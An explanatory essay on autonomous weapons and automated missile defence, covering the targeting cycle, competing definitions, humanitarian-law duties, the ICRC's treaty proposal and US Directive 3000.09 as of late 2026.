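# Autonomous Weapons, Automated Missile Defence and the Control of Machine Targeting

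## How a weapon finds and attacks a target without an operator

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks a target without an operator's intervention. An early example is the naval mine that explodes when a hull touches it. States agreed limits on such mines in 1907. For decades warships have carried guns that fire on incoming missiles automatically. Newer types include the loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles an area until it finds a target or an operator gives it one, and small attack drones with cameras and image-recognition software. Reports since 2024 describe attack drones that have killed people without an operator choosing the target. Since 2017, governments have discussed these weapons in the Group of Governmental Experts, a body of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose parties decide by consensus.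 The parties failed to open negotiations on new rules when they met in Geneva in November 2026.

In all of these weapons, a sensor reading triggers the attack. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, sound or radio signals. The profile may be a learned model or a simple pressure threshold, so the mechanism does not require AI. For the ICRC, the main consequence is that the user does not choose the particular object that triggers the strike, and probably will not know in advance which object it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

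### The targeting cycle in four weapons

An attack has six steps, together called the targeting cycle. A person or machine must detect an object, track its movement, identify what it is, select it for attack, engage it (apply force to it) and assess the result. Machines have long detected and tracked objects, and few people object to that. The arguments are about letting them identify and select targets. The table shows who or what performs each step in four weapons.

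| Step | Ship's close-in gun, automatic mode | Radar-seeking loitering munition | Drone that locks on to a chosen target | Drone that searches for a class of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Gun's radar | Munition's radio receiver | Operator, by video | Drone's camera and software |
| Track | Gun's radar | Munition's receiver | Operator, then the drone's software | Drone's software |
| Identify | Gun's computer, from speed and course | Munition's software, from the signal | Operator | Drone's software, from the image |
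| Select | Gun's computer | Munition's software | Operator | Drone's software |
| Engage | Gun | Munition | Drone, on the operator's order | Drone |
| Assess | Gun's radar, and the crew | People, with other sensors | People, often with a second drone | People, with other sensors |

A close-in gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, is a ship's last defence against an incoming missile. The crew decides when to switch it to automatic mode. The gun's radar then searches the sky, and its computer uses each object's speed and course to work out whether it threatens the ship. If it does, the gun opens fire, and the radar keeps tracking the target to determine whether more rounds are needed. The crew can watch and stop the gun.

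Before launching a radar-seeking loitering munition, of which Israel's Harpy is the best-known example, the crew sets the search area and loads a list of radar signals to attack. The munition then flies to the area on its own, circles, and compares the signals it receives with the list. When one matches, it steers towards the source and explodes there. The crew knows what kind of target the munition will strike, but not which radar it will be or when an enemy will switch one on. The signal also carries no information about the people who live or work beside the transmitter.

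An operator flies a lock-on drone by video link, finds a vehicle, judges it to be an enemy's and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then tracks the vehicle in the image and steers the drone into it, even if jamming (drowning the radio link in noise) cuts the operator off in the last seconds. This on-board steering at the end of a flight is called terminal guidance. The ICRC does not consider it enough to make a weapon autonomous, because a person has already selected the target. If the lock slips to a neighbouring car, the drone will hit something nobody chose, but that is a malfunction.

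A drone that searches for a class of object may have the same airframe, camera and warhead as one whose operator chooses the individual target. Its operator instead specifies an area, a time limit and a class such as "tank", and the software selects the individual target. A radar-seeking munition divides the task between operator and software in a similar way, but it recognises targets by their radar signals, which few civilian devices resemble. The drone relies on appearance, and many civilian vehicles look like military ones from above.

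The boundary between those two drones can be hard to draw. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, offers the most precise test. It classes a weapon as "semi-autonomous" if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends a drone against the tanks in a column that the operator has seen has therefore selected the targets, while one who sends it against any tank of that model in a valley has left the selection to software. The department also classes some missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, but only if crews follow procedures to maximise the probability that nothing except the chosen targets is in the seeker's view when it switches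 on.

### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand describes the operator's place in the targeting cycle, or "loop". A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until that person approves the attack. A person is on the loop if the weapon can attack without approval while the person watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop if nobody can approve or stop the attack.

These labels apply more accurately to a particular use of a weapon than to the weapon itself. The crew of a close-in gun is on the loop when the gun is in automatic mode, and in the loop if the crew must approve each burst. A loitering munition can have someone on the loop only if it has a working data link. The operator of a lock-on drone is in the loop until the target is marked, but may be unable to call the drone back a few seconds later.

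A weapon can be autonomous even with a person on the loop. Directive 3000.09 uses the term "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system" for weapons whose operators can intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". Supervision is of little use if the operator has no time to intervene. The ICRC finds that people supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time, and that militaries use most of them only where civilians are absent. US policy normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. It exempts from this review supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden attacks or saturation (more incoming weapons than a defence can engage in the time it has), as long as they select equipment, and not people, as targets.

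A decision-support system is software that proposes targets for a person to approve. It may detect, track and identify thousands of objects and rank them by importance, but a person selects the targets and a separate weapon applies the force. For this reason the ICRC excludes such software from its definition of an autonomous weapon. The definition does not depend on how sophisticated a system is or how much harm it could do, so it covers a contact mine but not an advanced system that draws up the target list for an entire air campaign. Only the person's approval separates decision support from an autonomous weapon, and the value of that approval depends on how much time and information the person has.

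### Two definitions

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a report containing elements for a possible international instrument. Paragraph 25, quoted by Aurel Sari in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that combines weapons and technological components and is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...".

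The two texts agree on the core definition but differ in the details. The Group's description covers only attacks that cause loss of life, while the Pentagon's policy also covers non-lethal force, including force with no physical impact. The Pentagon's policy excludes mines, which the ICRC treats as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The Group lists identification as a separate function, which delegations had disputed in earlier talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* records that the 2012 version of the American directive referred to a "human operator" and that the 2023 revision dropped the adjective. The change is smaller than it looks because the revised glossary defines an operator as a person.

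Both definitions classify a weapon by what it can do. Before the Group adopted its report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how the Group understood paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript of the meeting, whether the description covers a system depends only on its capabilities, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. A gun whose crew usually approves each burst would therefore still qualify if it has an automatic mode, and a gun intended for missiles would presumably qualify if it could also fire on a crewed aircraft. In den Bosch also distinguished between a group and a class of targets in nearly the same way as the Pentagon. A weapon can fall outside the description if the people who plan or carry out the attack have themselves determined the group of targets, such as a particular formation, but it falls inside if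 they name only a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack. Under either definition, then, the radar-seeking munition and the searching drone are autonomous weapons and the lock-on drone is not.

### Four legal duties

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. Much of it is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and many of the treaty's rules on attacks also bind states as customary law. The duties under humanitarian law fall on people, and the ICRC stresses that a person always decides to launch an autonomous weapon, whatever the machine does afterwards, and that this person must judge whether the attack is lawful.

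A soldier with a rifle judges whether a shot is lawful moments before firing, but the user of an autonomous weapon may have to make that judgement hours before it strikes. The ICRC holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, since nobody can make a legal judgement after that point. The user must therefore be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, will be lawful. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, and a later starting point would change how much a commander has to foresee.

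**Distinction** is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. If the searching drone's target class is "tank", the duty is comparatively easy to meet, because a tank is a military objective by nature and will very probably still be one an hour after launch. If the class is "pickup truck", because enemy soldiers are using pickups, the drone may strike a family fleeing in a similar one. A civilian vehicle that an army has borrowed is a lawful target only while it serves the army, and a camera image does not show how the vehicle has been used. The duty is harder still to meet when the targets are people, because the law protects combatants who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a soldier can become protected within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands,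 a movement that sensors might not distinguish from that of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire.

**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both are harder to judge with the radar-seeking munition, because the crew does not know which radar will transmit first. One radar may stand in an empty field and another beside an apartment block, and the military value of destroying them may also differ. If several munitions are clearing a path through an enemy's air defences as part of one larger operation, the ICRC accepts that a commander may assess the advantage of each strike in light of that operation. Otherwise, each strike has to be justifiable separately. In practice, the commander can comply by drawing the search area tightly enough to exclude the apartment block,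 which is why the ICRC wants limits on area, duration and number of strikes.

**Precautions in attack** are the steps that attackers must take to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing the weapon and method that will do least harm, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and cancelling the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Attackers must take every feasible precaution, meaning every precaution that is practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. The crew of a ship with a close-in gun must take most of these precautions before a missile arrives. They can check civilian air and sea traffic, keep the automatic mode off until there is a threat, and leave someone at the console to stop the gun. Hardly anything else is practicable once a missile is seconds away. If a slow drone approaches the same ship in a busy harbour, the crew may have time to look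 and to fire by hand. They may then have a duty to do so, because in the ICRC's view the speed of an autonomous weapon does not excuse its user from a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed.

**Legal review** comes earlier than the other three duties. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer of the lock-on drone would want to know whether the lock holds in smoke, at dusk, or when a bus drives between the drone and its target. Suppose the drone passes, and a year later a software update lets it pick its own targets, with no change to the airframe. The ICRC holds that any modification that alters a weapon's function requires a new review, and Directive 3000.09 requires new senior approval when a modification makes an existing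 weapon autonomous. Software that continues to learn in the field is a harder problem, because the weapon in use may no longer be the one the reviewer examined. Article 36 also binds only the parties to the Protocol, and each state reviews its own weapons. Turkey, which is not a party, stated for the record before the Group adopted its report that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

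### Four positions

Governments, companies and campaigners hold four main positions. Supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning those that target people and limiting the others to military objectives by nature. Others think existing law is sufficient if states apply it through their own national rules. Russia took this position in September 2026 at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, where its delegate saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions. Advocates of military autonomy argue that armed forces need weapons that still work when the radio link fails or when attacks come faster than people can react, and that such weapons can spare lives. A fourth group, including Dario Amodei,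 chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though later AI might be.

One government can hold more than one of these views. Russia's delegate also told the meeting that autonomous weapons could bring large humanitarian advantages. The disagreements are partly about principle, above all whether a machine should ever select a human being as a target, but many depend on facts. The hope that autonomy will spare lives and the sceptics' doubts about AI both depend on how often machines choose the right targets. People who trust existing law assume that commanders can foresee what a weapon will strike, and that a court can hold somebody responsible when it strikes the wrong thing. Keeping a person on the loop works only if that person can supervise a weapon that must fire within seconds, and keeping one in the loop is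 a safeguard only if approving a machine's list of targets amounts to control. The military argument depends on whether air defences can stop attackers that need no operator, and on whether an enemy can hack, jam or deceive the weapons. A treaty would need rules that rival powers will accept and a way to check compliance, even though a permitted drone and a forbidden one may differ only by a software update.

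## The case for a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest

The leading proposal for a treaty, from the ICRC, would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot predict, and would limit how armed forces use the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, backed this outline in *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president jointly called for the same two bans in August 2026. By the middle of the November conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument of some kind, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

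Some supporters first wanted a broader ban. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that only an absolute ban on fully autonomous weapons would deal with all of their dangers. Its later treaty model, *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, would instead require people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force and would make weapons that operate without it illegal. Definitions of the phrase vary, but it roughly means that people know enough about each use of force and have enough power over it. Ten delegations to the CCW, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, combined these ideas. They wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons, anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and any autonomous weapons that lacked sufficient predictability or oversight (Human Rights Watch, 2021).

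### Two bans and a set of limits

The ban on unpredictable weapons would cover any weapon whose user cannot understand, predict and explain how it functions and what effects it will have. The ICRC derives this ban from the customary rule against indiscriminate weapons. Someone who cannot foresee what a weapon will strike cannot direct it at a military objective, so using it is "tantamount to blind firing". The user would need to know what the sensors measure, what the target profile contains, how the weapon reacts to enemy deception and how it might malfunction. A weapon could be legal in open desert but illegal in a town, because the ban would apply to the circumstances of use as well as to design.

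The ICRC expects weapons that use machine learning to be among those that fail this test, especially if their software can change after activation. It also names some swarms, in which the drones' interactions produce behaviour that nobody programmed. It is unclear how many of today's weapons this would cover, because the ICRC's phrase "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" leaves negotiators to decide what counts as sufficient. Engineers can freeze an image-recognition model and measure its error rate in many conditions, but they usually cannot explain why it labelled a particular image a tank. A treaty that demanded such explanations would ban most drones that recognise targets by camera, while one that accepted tested error rates would ban far fewer.

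The other ban would cover weapons that anyone designs or uses to target people directly. All remaining autonomous weapons would be subject to limits, which reduce the number of situations that a user has to foresee:

- **Target type:** only military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.
- **Duration and area:** limits on how long the weapon is active and how far it can range.
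- **Scale:** a limit on how many targets it can engage.
- **Situation:** use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision:** as far as feasible, a person who can watch the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Where this is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

The ICRC's position paper gives no figures for hours, square kilometres or numbers of strikes.

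### What would remain lawful

Applied to the four weapons described earlier, and to two variants of the searching drone, the proposal would work roughly as follows.

| Weapon | Under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun, automatic mode | Lawful within the limits: missiles are military objectives by nature, and the crew can stop the gun |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | Lawful within the limits, so only where no civilians are near the radars |
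| Drone that locks on to a chosen target | Outside the new rules, because a person selects the target; existing law applies |
| Drone that searches for tanks | Lawful within the limits if its user can sufficiently predict and explain its behaviour; otherwise banned |
| Drone that searches for pickup trucks | Unlawful, because a pickup is a military objective only while an army uses it |
| Drone that searches for people | Banned |

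The ICRC notes that air defences generally run on simple rules instead of AI, which makes them easier to predict. But a ground-based system that defends a city fits the proposal less well than a ship's gun does. It targets missiles, but it intercepts them above civilians, so a literal reading of the proposal's limit on situations of use would forbid its automatic mode where people need it most. Negotiators would have to write an exception, or define the presence of civilians as their presence at the target, not on the ground below.

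Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* criticises a "ban or bust" mentality. That criticism applies more to the absolute ban proposed in 2016 than to the ICRC's plan. According to Al-Monitor (2026), Laurent Gisel of the ICRC stressed in August 2026 that the organisation was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

### Legal judgement depends on context

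The ICRC's main legal argument runs as follows:

1. Whether an attack is lawful depends on circumstances that can change quickly and that no general description fully captures.
2. The law requires people to judge those circumstances.
3. The user of an autonomous weapon has to make that judgement at activation, without knowing what the weapon will strike, or where and when.
4. The user can therefore comply only if tight limits make every possible strike foreseeable. When the targets are people, no realistic limits are tight enough.

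Most of the dispute is about the last step, which the ICRC supports with cases in which the same outward behaviour has different legal meanings. A civilian who steals weapons from a base remains protected from attack if the motive is to sell them, but not if it is to help the enemy. Some states, including the United States and Canada, treat a white flag as an offer to negotiate, while others, including France and Belgium, treat it as surrender. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently in pain, or crawl towards the enemy for medical help.

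Critics can answer that some battlefields are simpler than this. Suppose an army knows that a trench holds only enemy soldiers and that no civilians live for miles around. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon there for ten minutes can foresee its effects about as well as an artillery officer can foresee the effects of shelling the trench. The artillery crew cannot see which soldiers are wounded either, and its fire may still be lawful.

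The ICRC's point about scale offers a reply. Unlike a shell, which lands where the crew aimed it, a swarm that searches for human shapes would seek out soldiers already lying wounded and might leave no survivors. Depending on the circumstances, that could violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared. The ICRC concedes that lawful use may be possible in theory, but argues from experience with landmines that armed forces overwhelmingly do not use such weapons lawfully in practice. States restricted mines in 1980 and added requirements for fencing, monitoring and limited lifespans in 1996. Most then judged these measures insufficient and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The comparison is imperfect, since a mine can lie in a field for decades and a small drone's battery lasts for minutes. It is closer for weapons that can wait on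 the ground for someone to pass.

Better machine recognition would weaken the argument. The ICRC says that no formula could capture the signs of surrender or injury, but a learned model does not need its programmers to write one down. A camera cannot see a motive such as the thief's, but often a soldier cannot either. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) disputes the claim that greater precision will protect civilians, on the grounds that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". That is a fair reason not to assume that technology will help, but it is weak evidence about autonomy, because the destruction in those wars also depends on what commanders chose to attack.

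### Killing by classification

The argument from dignity would still apply to a weapon that never made a mistake. Peter Asaro, a philosopher, argued in 2012 that a person must deliberate before taking a life, and that people may not delegate this to an automated process. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that a human being has to take the decision to use lethal force and bear the moral cost of each death. Human Rights Watch makes a similar case: a machine cannot appreciate the value of a life, and it lacks the resistance to killing that most people feel. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

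1. Respect for a person's dignity requires that whoever kills that person recognises a human being and judges that the killing is justified.
2. When a weapon selects people by matching sensor data to a profile, nobody makes that judgement about the person it strikes.
3. Such a weapon therefore violates the dignity of the people it kills, including combatants whom a soldier could lawfully have shot.

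Death by artillery seems no more dignified than death by drone. A gunner several kilometres away does not know who is in the trench, and a shell is no more able to value human life than a drone is. If using the drone is wrong under the first premise, much of modern warfare appears to be wrong too. A person also decides to launch the drone, as the ICRC itself insists in its legal argument, so it is not obvious that a machine has taken over the decision to kill.

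One reply is that an artillery crew attacks a place, and whoever is there may die, whereas a drone with a human target profile examines individuals and selects some of them to be killed because their data match a pattern. The ICRC says this reduces people to "data points". This reply distinguishes drones from artillery, but it does not cover landmines, which do not select among people and are the ICRC's closest precedent. A supporter could instead say that the wrong lies in killing without any judgement about the individual, but that applies to artillery as well as landmines. It may be more consistent to accept that artillery has this fault too, and to argue that this is no reason to add another weapon that shares it.

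Tank crews are a further difficulty for the dignity argument. The ICRC would let an autonomous weapon destroy a tank, although the soldiers inside would die without anyone having considered them individually. The weapon matches the vehicle, not the people, to a target profile, but that distinction would mean little to the crew. The argument is stronger for policing, where there is usually no battle that could make someone a lawful target by status. In policing, human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC warns that police and security forces might adopt anti-personnel autonomous weapons once armies had developed them.

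Anyone who accepts the first premise has a reason to support a ban however accurate the weapons become, but people who judge weapons only by how many people they kill, and whom, will not find that reason persuasive.

### Cheap weapons and the threshold for force

Supporters also argue that states should agree limits before autonomous weapons spread to many states and armed groups. They say the weapons are cheap and fairly easy to build, and that without operators, a small group could launch more attacks than it has trained pilots. Leaders would also risk fewer of their own soldiers, which may make them readier to attack. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, adds that armed groups could use the weapons for genocide or assassination. It also warns of "flash wars", in which opposing systems react to each other in unexpected ways and escalate a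 conflict before people can intervene. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), published on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, predicts that the harm will fall hardest on those least able to build such weapons or resist them.

The low cost of autonomous weapons can also be used to argue against the treaty. If a small group can build one from commercial parts, a treaty will not stop it, and only law-abiding armies will give anything up. The ICRC answers that bans have worked without everyone obeying them. Mine casualties have fallen greatly since the 1997 treaty, even though some military powers refuse to give up mines before their rivals do. A ban also affects government buyers and professional manufacturers, which can produce far more weapons than a workshop can.

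The ICRC considers the most successful bans to be those adopted before a weapon reached the battlefield, such as the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent, but it was probably easy to agree on because armies had other ways to do the same job. Many armies now regard drones as essential, and reports of attacks in which no operator chose the target suggest that the time for a purely preventive ban is passing.

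The claim about leaders' readiness to use force is harder to assess. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted aircraft already let governments attack without risking a crew, so the claim depends on how much autonomy adds. It plausibly adds most where the need for trained operators or radio links is the main limit on attacks. The Institute's guide gives reasons to expect more violence but no measurement of the effect.

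### The specific ban on weapons that target people

Two weeks after the Geneva conference failed to open negotiations, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 3 December 2026) argued for an urgent return to a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The ICRC had pressed for this ban before the conference, objecting in August that the Group of Governmental Experts' draft elements did not include it. It also objected that the chair had dropped a provision, still in the December 2025 text, that limited targets to military objectives by nature.

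The ICRC proposed wording for both. Its new paragraph on people would prohibit the development and use of weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording is modelled on the landmine ban and covers weapons that use a simple heat sensor as well as those that use an advanced recognition model. It applies to use as well as design, so an army could not avoid the ban by buying a general-purpose drone and loading a human target profile later.

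Such a ban is easier to apply than a rule that depends on circumstances. A commander would not have to estimate how likely a weapon is to recognise a surrender, because the weapon would not be allowed to target people at all. But the ban would also forbid uses that might have been lawful, such as the attack on the isolated trench. An army under attack by infantry would give up more than a navy that uses autonomous weapons only against missiles. The army could still use remotely piloted and lock-on drones against soldiers, but an enemy who jammed its radio links early enough could prevent its operators from choosing targets.

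A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not be enough on its own. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, supports the ban but stresses that it would leave many other urgent concerns unaddressed. A weapon that targets only vehicles can still hit a bus, so the ICRC also wants limits on the weapons that are not banned.

A mandate in November would not have guaranteed either measure. The ICRC was willing to begin negotiations on the elements as they stood and to argue for its additions during the talks. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had formally proposed talks that would build on those elements. But their proposal outlined no specific prohibitions (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

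## The case that existing law and national rules are enough

Opponents and supporters of a treaty agree that humanitarian law already binds anyone who launches an autonomous weapon. That law names few weapons and mostly regulates how people use them, so the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to a drone with image-recognition software as they do to a rifle. The ICRC itself derives its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons from an existing rule. Opponents therefore say that much of that ban would repeat what states have already accepted, in new wording that states would have to argue about again.

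A ban on machines targeting people would be new law, and opponents can object that it would stay in force even if machines became good at recognising surrender. The general duties in existing law would not need to be renegotiated as weapons improve, because they already allow a commander to use a more reliable weapon in more places.

The drawback of that flexibility is that the general duties do not settle whether an hour is too long for a weapon to search, or ten square kilometres too wide an area. Two governments can claim to follow the law while one lets its drones search for ten minutes and the other for a day. Russia and the United States both resist binding limits on such details, but they disagree about what to do instead.

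### Washington's preference for voluntary norms

The United States set out most of its case in papers for the Group of Governmental Experts between 2018 and 2023. In 2018 it objected to "human control" as a standard because governments understand the phrase differently. It argued that the real issue is whether a weapon carries out its users' intentions, and that more manual control does not always help. A pilot who aims an unguided bomb by eye controls more of the attack than one who releases a guided bomb, but is more likely to hit the wrong building.

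In 2023 the United States and six partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons based on existing humanitarian law. The articles would have prohibited weapons designed to attack civilians, for example, but contained no general ban on targeting people.

The other part of the American approach is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. It is not legally binding, but states that endorse it agree to conduct legal reviews of weapons, test them throughout their service lives, train users to recognise automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), and build in the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024.

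A voluntary text can spread good practice quickly, and no rival can veto it. But it is also easy to change. The declaration's February 2023 version included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that states began endorsing that November left it out. Neither Russia nor China has endorsed the declaration, and many of the states that did are American allies that might have tested their weapons carefully anyway.

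### Moscow's claim that the law has no gap

Russia argues in its papers to the Group that humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and does not need modernising. It accepts that people must keep control over these weapons, but wants each state to choose how, for instance through reliability requirements, limits on a weapon's missions, or the ability to deactivate it. Russia's position leaves less room for voluntary norms than the American one. If the law is already complete, an international list of good practices would at best remind states of their obligations, and it could create expectations that Russia never agreed to.

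Russia also argued in 2017 that rules were premature because no working examples of such weapons existed. That objection is now hard to defend. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Russia itself as already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. India has also called a binding treaty premature, partly because states disagreed about what the weapons were. The description of these weapons that the Group adopted by consensus in September 2026 weakens that argument, although states can agree on what to discuss much more easily than on what to forbid.

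Russia's argument that existing law has no gap does not depend on timing, but it makes control of autonomous weapons depend entirely on how each government applies that law. The United States has published the most detailed national rule.

### How Directive 3000.09 works

The directive covers weapons from design to use. Its central requirement is that a weapon's design let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, noted that "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in the department's policy. People can exercise judgement earlier, when they choose the area, the duration and the kind of target, so a drone that searches for tanks could meet the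 standard.

Officials deal with a proposed weapon in roughly this order:

1. **Classify it.** A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected, such as the lock-on drone, needs no senior review.
2. **Check for an exemption.** Besides the supervised defence of bases and crewed ships or vehicles, the directive exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels by attacking equipment. It also exempts weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. Officials must document why an exemption applies.
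3. **Approve development.** The under secretaries for policy and for research, with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input.
4. **Test it.** Testers must use realistic conditions, with an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must also look for unexpected behaviour and test resistance to cyberattack.
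5. **Approve fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The three officials then check test results, training, controls and a completed legal review.

The radar-seeking munition and the searching drone would go through all five steps unless an earlier approval covered them. A ship's close-in gun would qualify for an exemption from senior review but would still need testing and a legal review. The exemption depends on the intended use, so if a weapon was exempted for defending a base, a commander needs new approval to use its automatic mode in an offensive.

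The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review by three officials in cases of "urgent military need". As worded, the waiver clause covers only that review, so the separate sections on testing and legal review still apply. Congress has since required notice of waivers, in a provision that AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists as enacted.

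The directive sets no maximum error rate. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's aims, and leaves officials to decide what is acceptable. The policy also doesn't ban any particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023). It is a procedure for making decisions, and how strict it is depends on the people who apply it.

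### Its uncertain status in late 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. In the order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he also told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI while ensuring that AI systems are reliable and controllable. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

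Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. In a letter excerpted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American or allied troops. Host countries might then withdraw basing or overflight rights, so an enemy would have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a poorly tested weapon.

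The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill is more specific about what human judgement requires. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system must record how it selected its targets. If applied strictly, these terms could rule out a drone that searches for targets after losing its radio link. The 2023 directive, by contrast, lets a weapon meet its limits by breaking off an attack on its own. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses.

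The committee's text urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy. It would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to show that weapons work against adaptive enemies. A legal duty to test achieves little if the testers lack staff and ranges, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee's version would instead tell the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS also argues for covering any software that can select targets and direct weapons at them without an operator, since the decision to strike may be made in that software and not on the drone. Congress had not settled the matter by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails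 on Military Use of AI*, was still urging it to put safeguards in the bill.

### Legal reviews and weapons that change

Outside the United States, the case for relying on existing law rests largely on the weapons reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. The article does not prescribe a procedure, but government lawyers typically study the weapon's design, intended use and test results, with advice from engineers, doctors and military officers. They check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. They can approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions.

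Whether an autonomous weapon can be used lawfully depends largely on the conditions of use. A drone that reliably finds tanks in open desert may mistake lorries for tanks in a town, so lawyers need error rates for the places where the army plans to use it. They might then approve the drone only for areas without civilian traffic.

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but according to published counts, around twenty states or fewer are known to have a regular review procedure. The United States is not a party but has reviewed new weapons since 1974. Other governments may conduct reviews without announcing them, and Article 36 does not require states to publish the results. Still, a government that says existing law is enough should be able to show that it has a procedure for applying that law to new weapons.

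Retraining makes the lawyers' task harder because it can make the error rates they examined out of date. Suppose an army retrains its searching drone every week on fresh footage to recognise newly camouflaged tanks. The new model may find more tanks but also mistake more tractors for tanks, because training on one kind of image can change how a model classifies others.

Directive 3000.09 deals with this mainly through testing. If the way a system operates changes, including through machine learning, its safety features must be tested again (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The system needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The directive also requires evidence that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly, which helps them correct errors but leaves less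 time to look for new ones.

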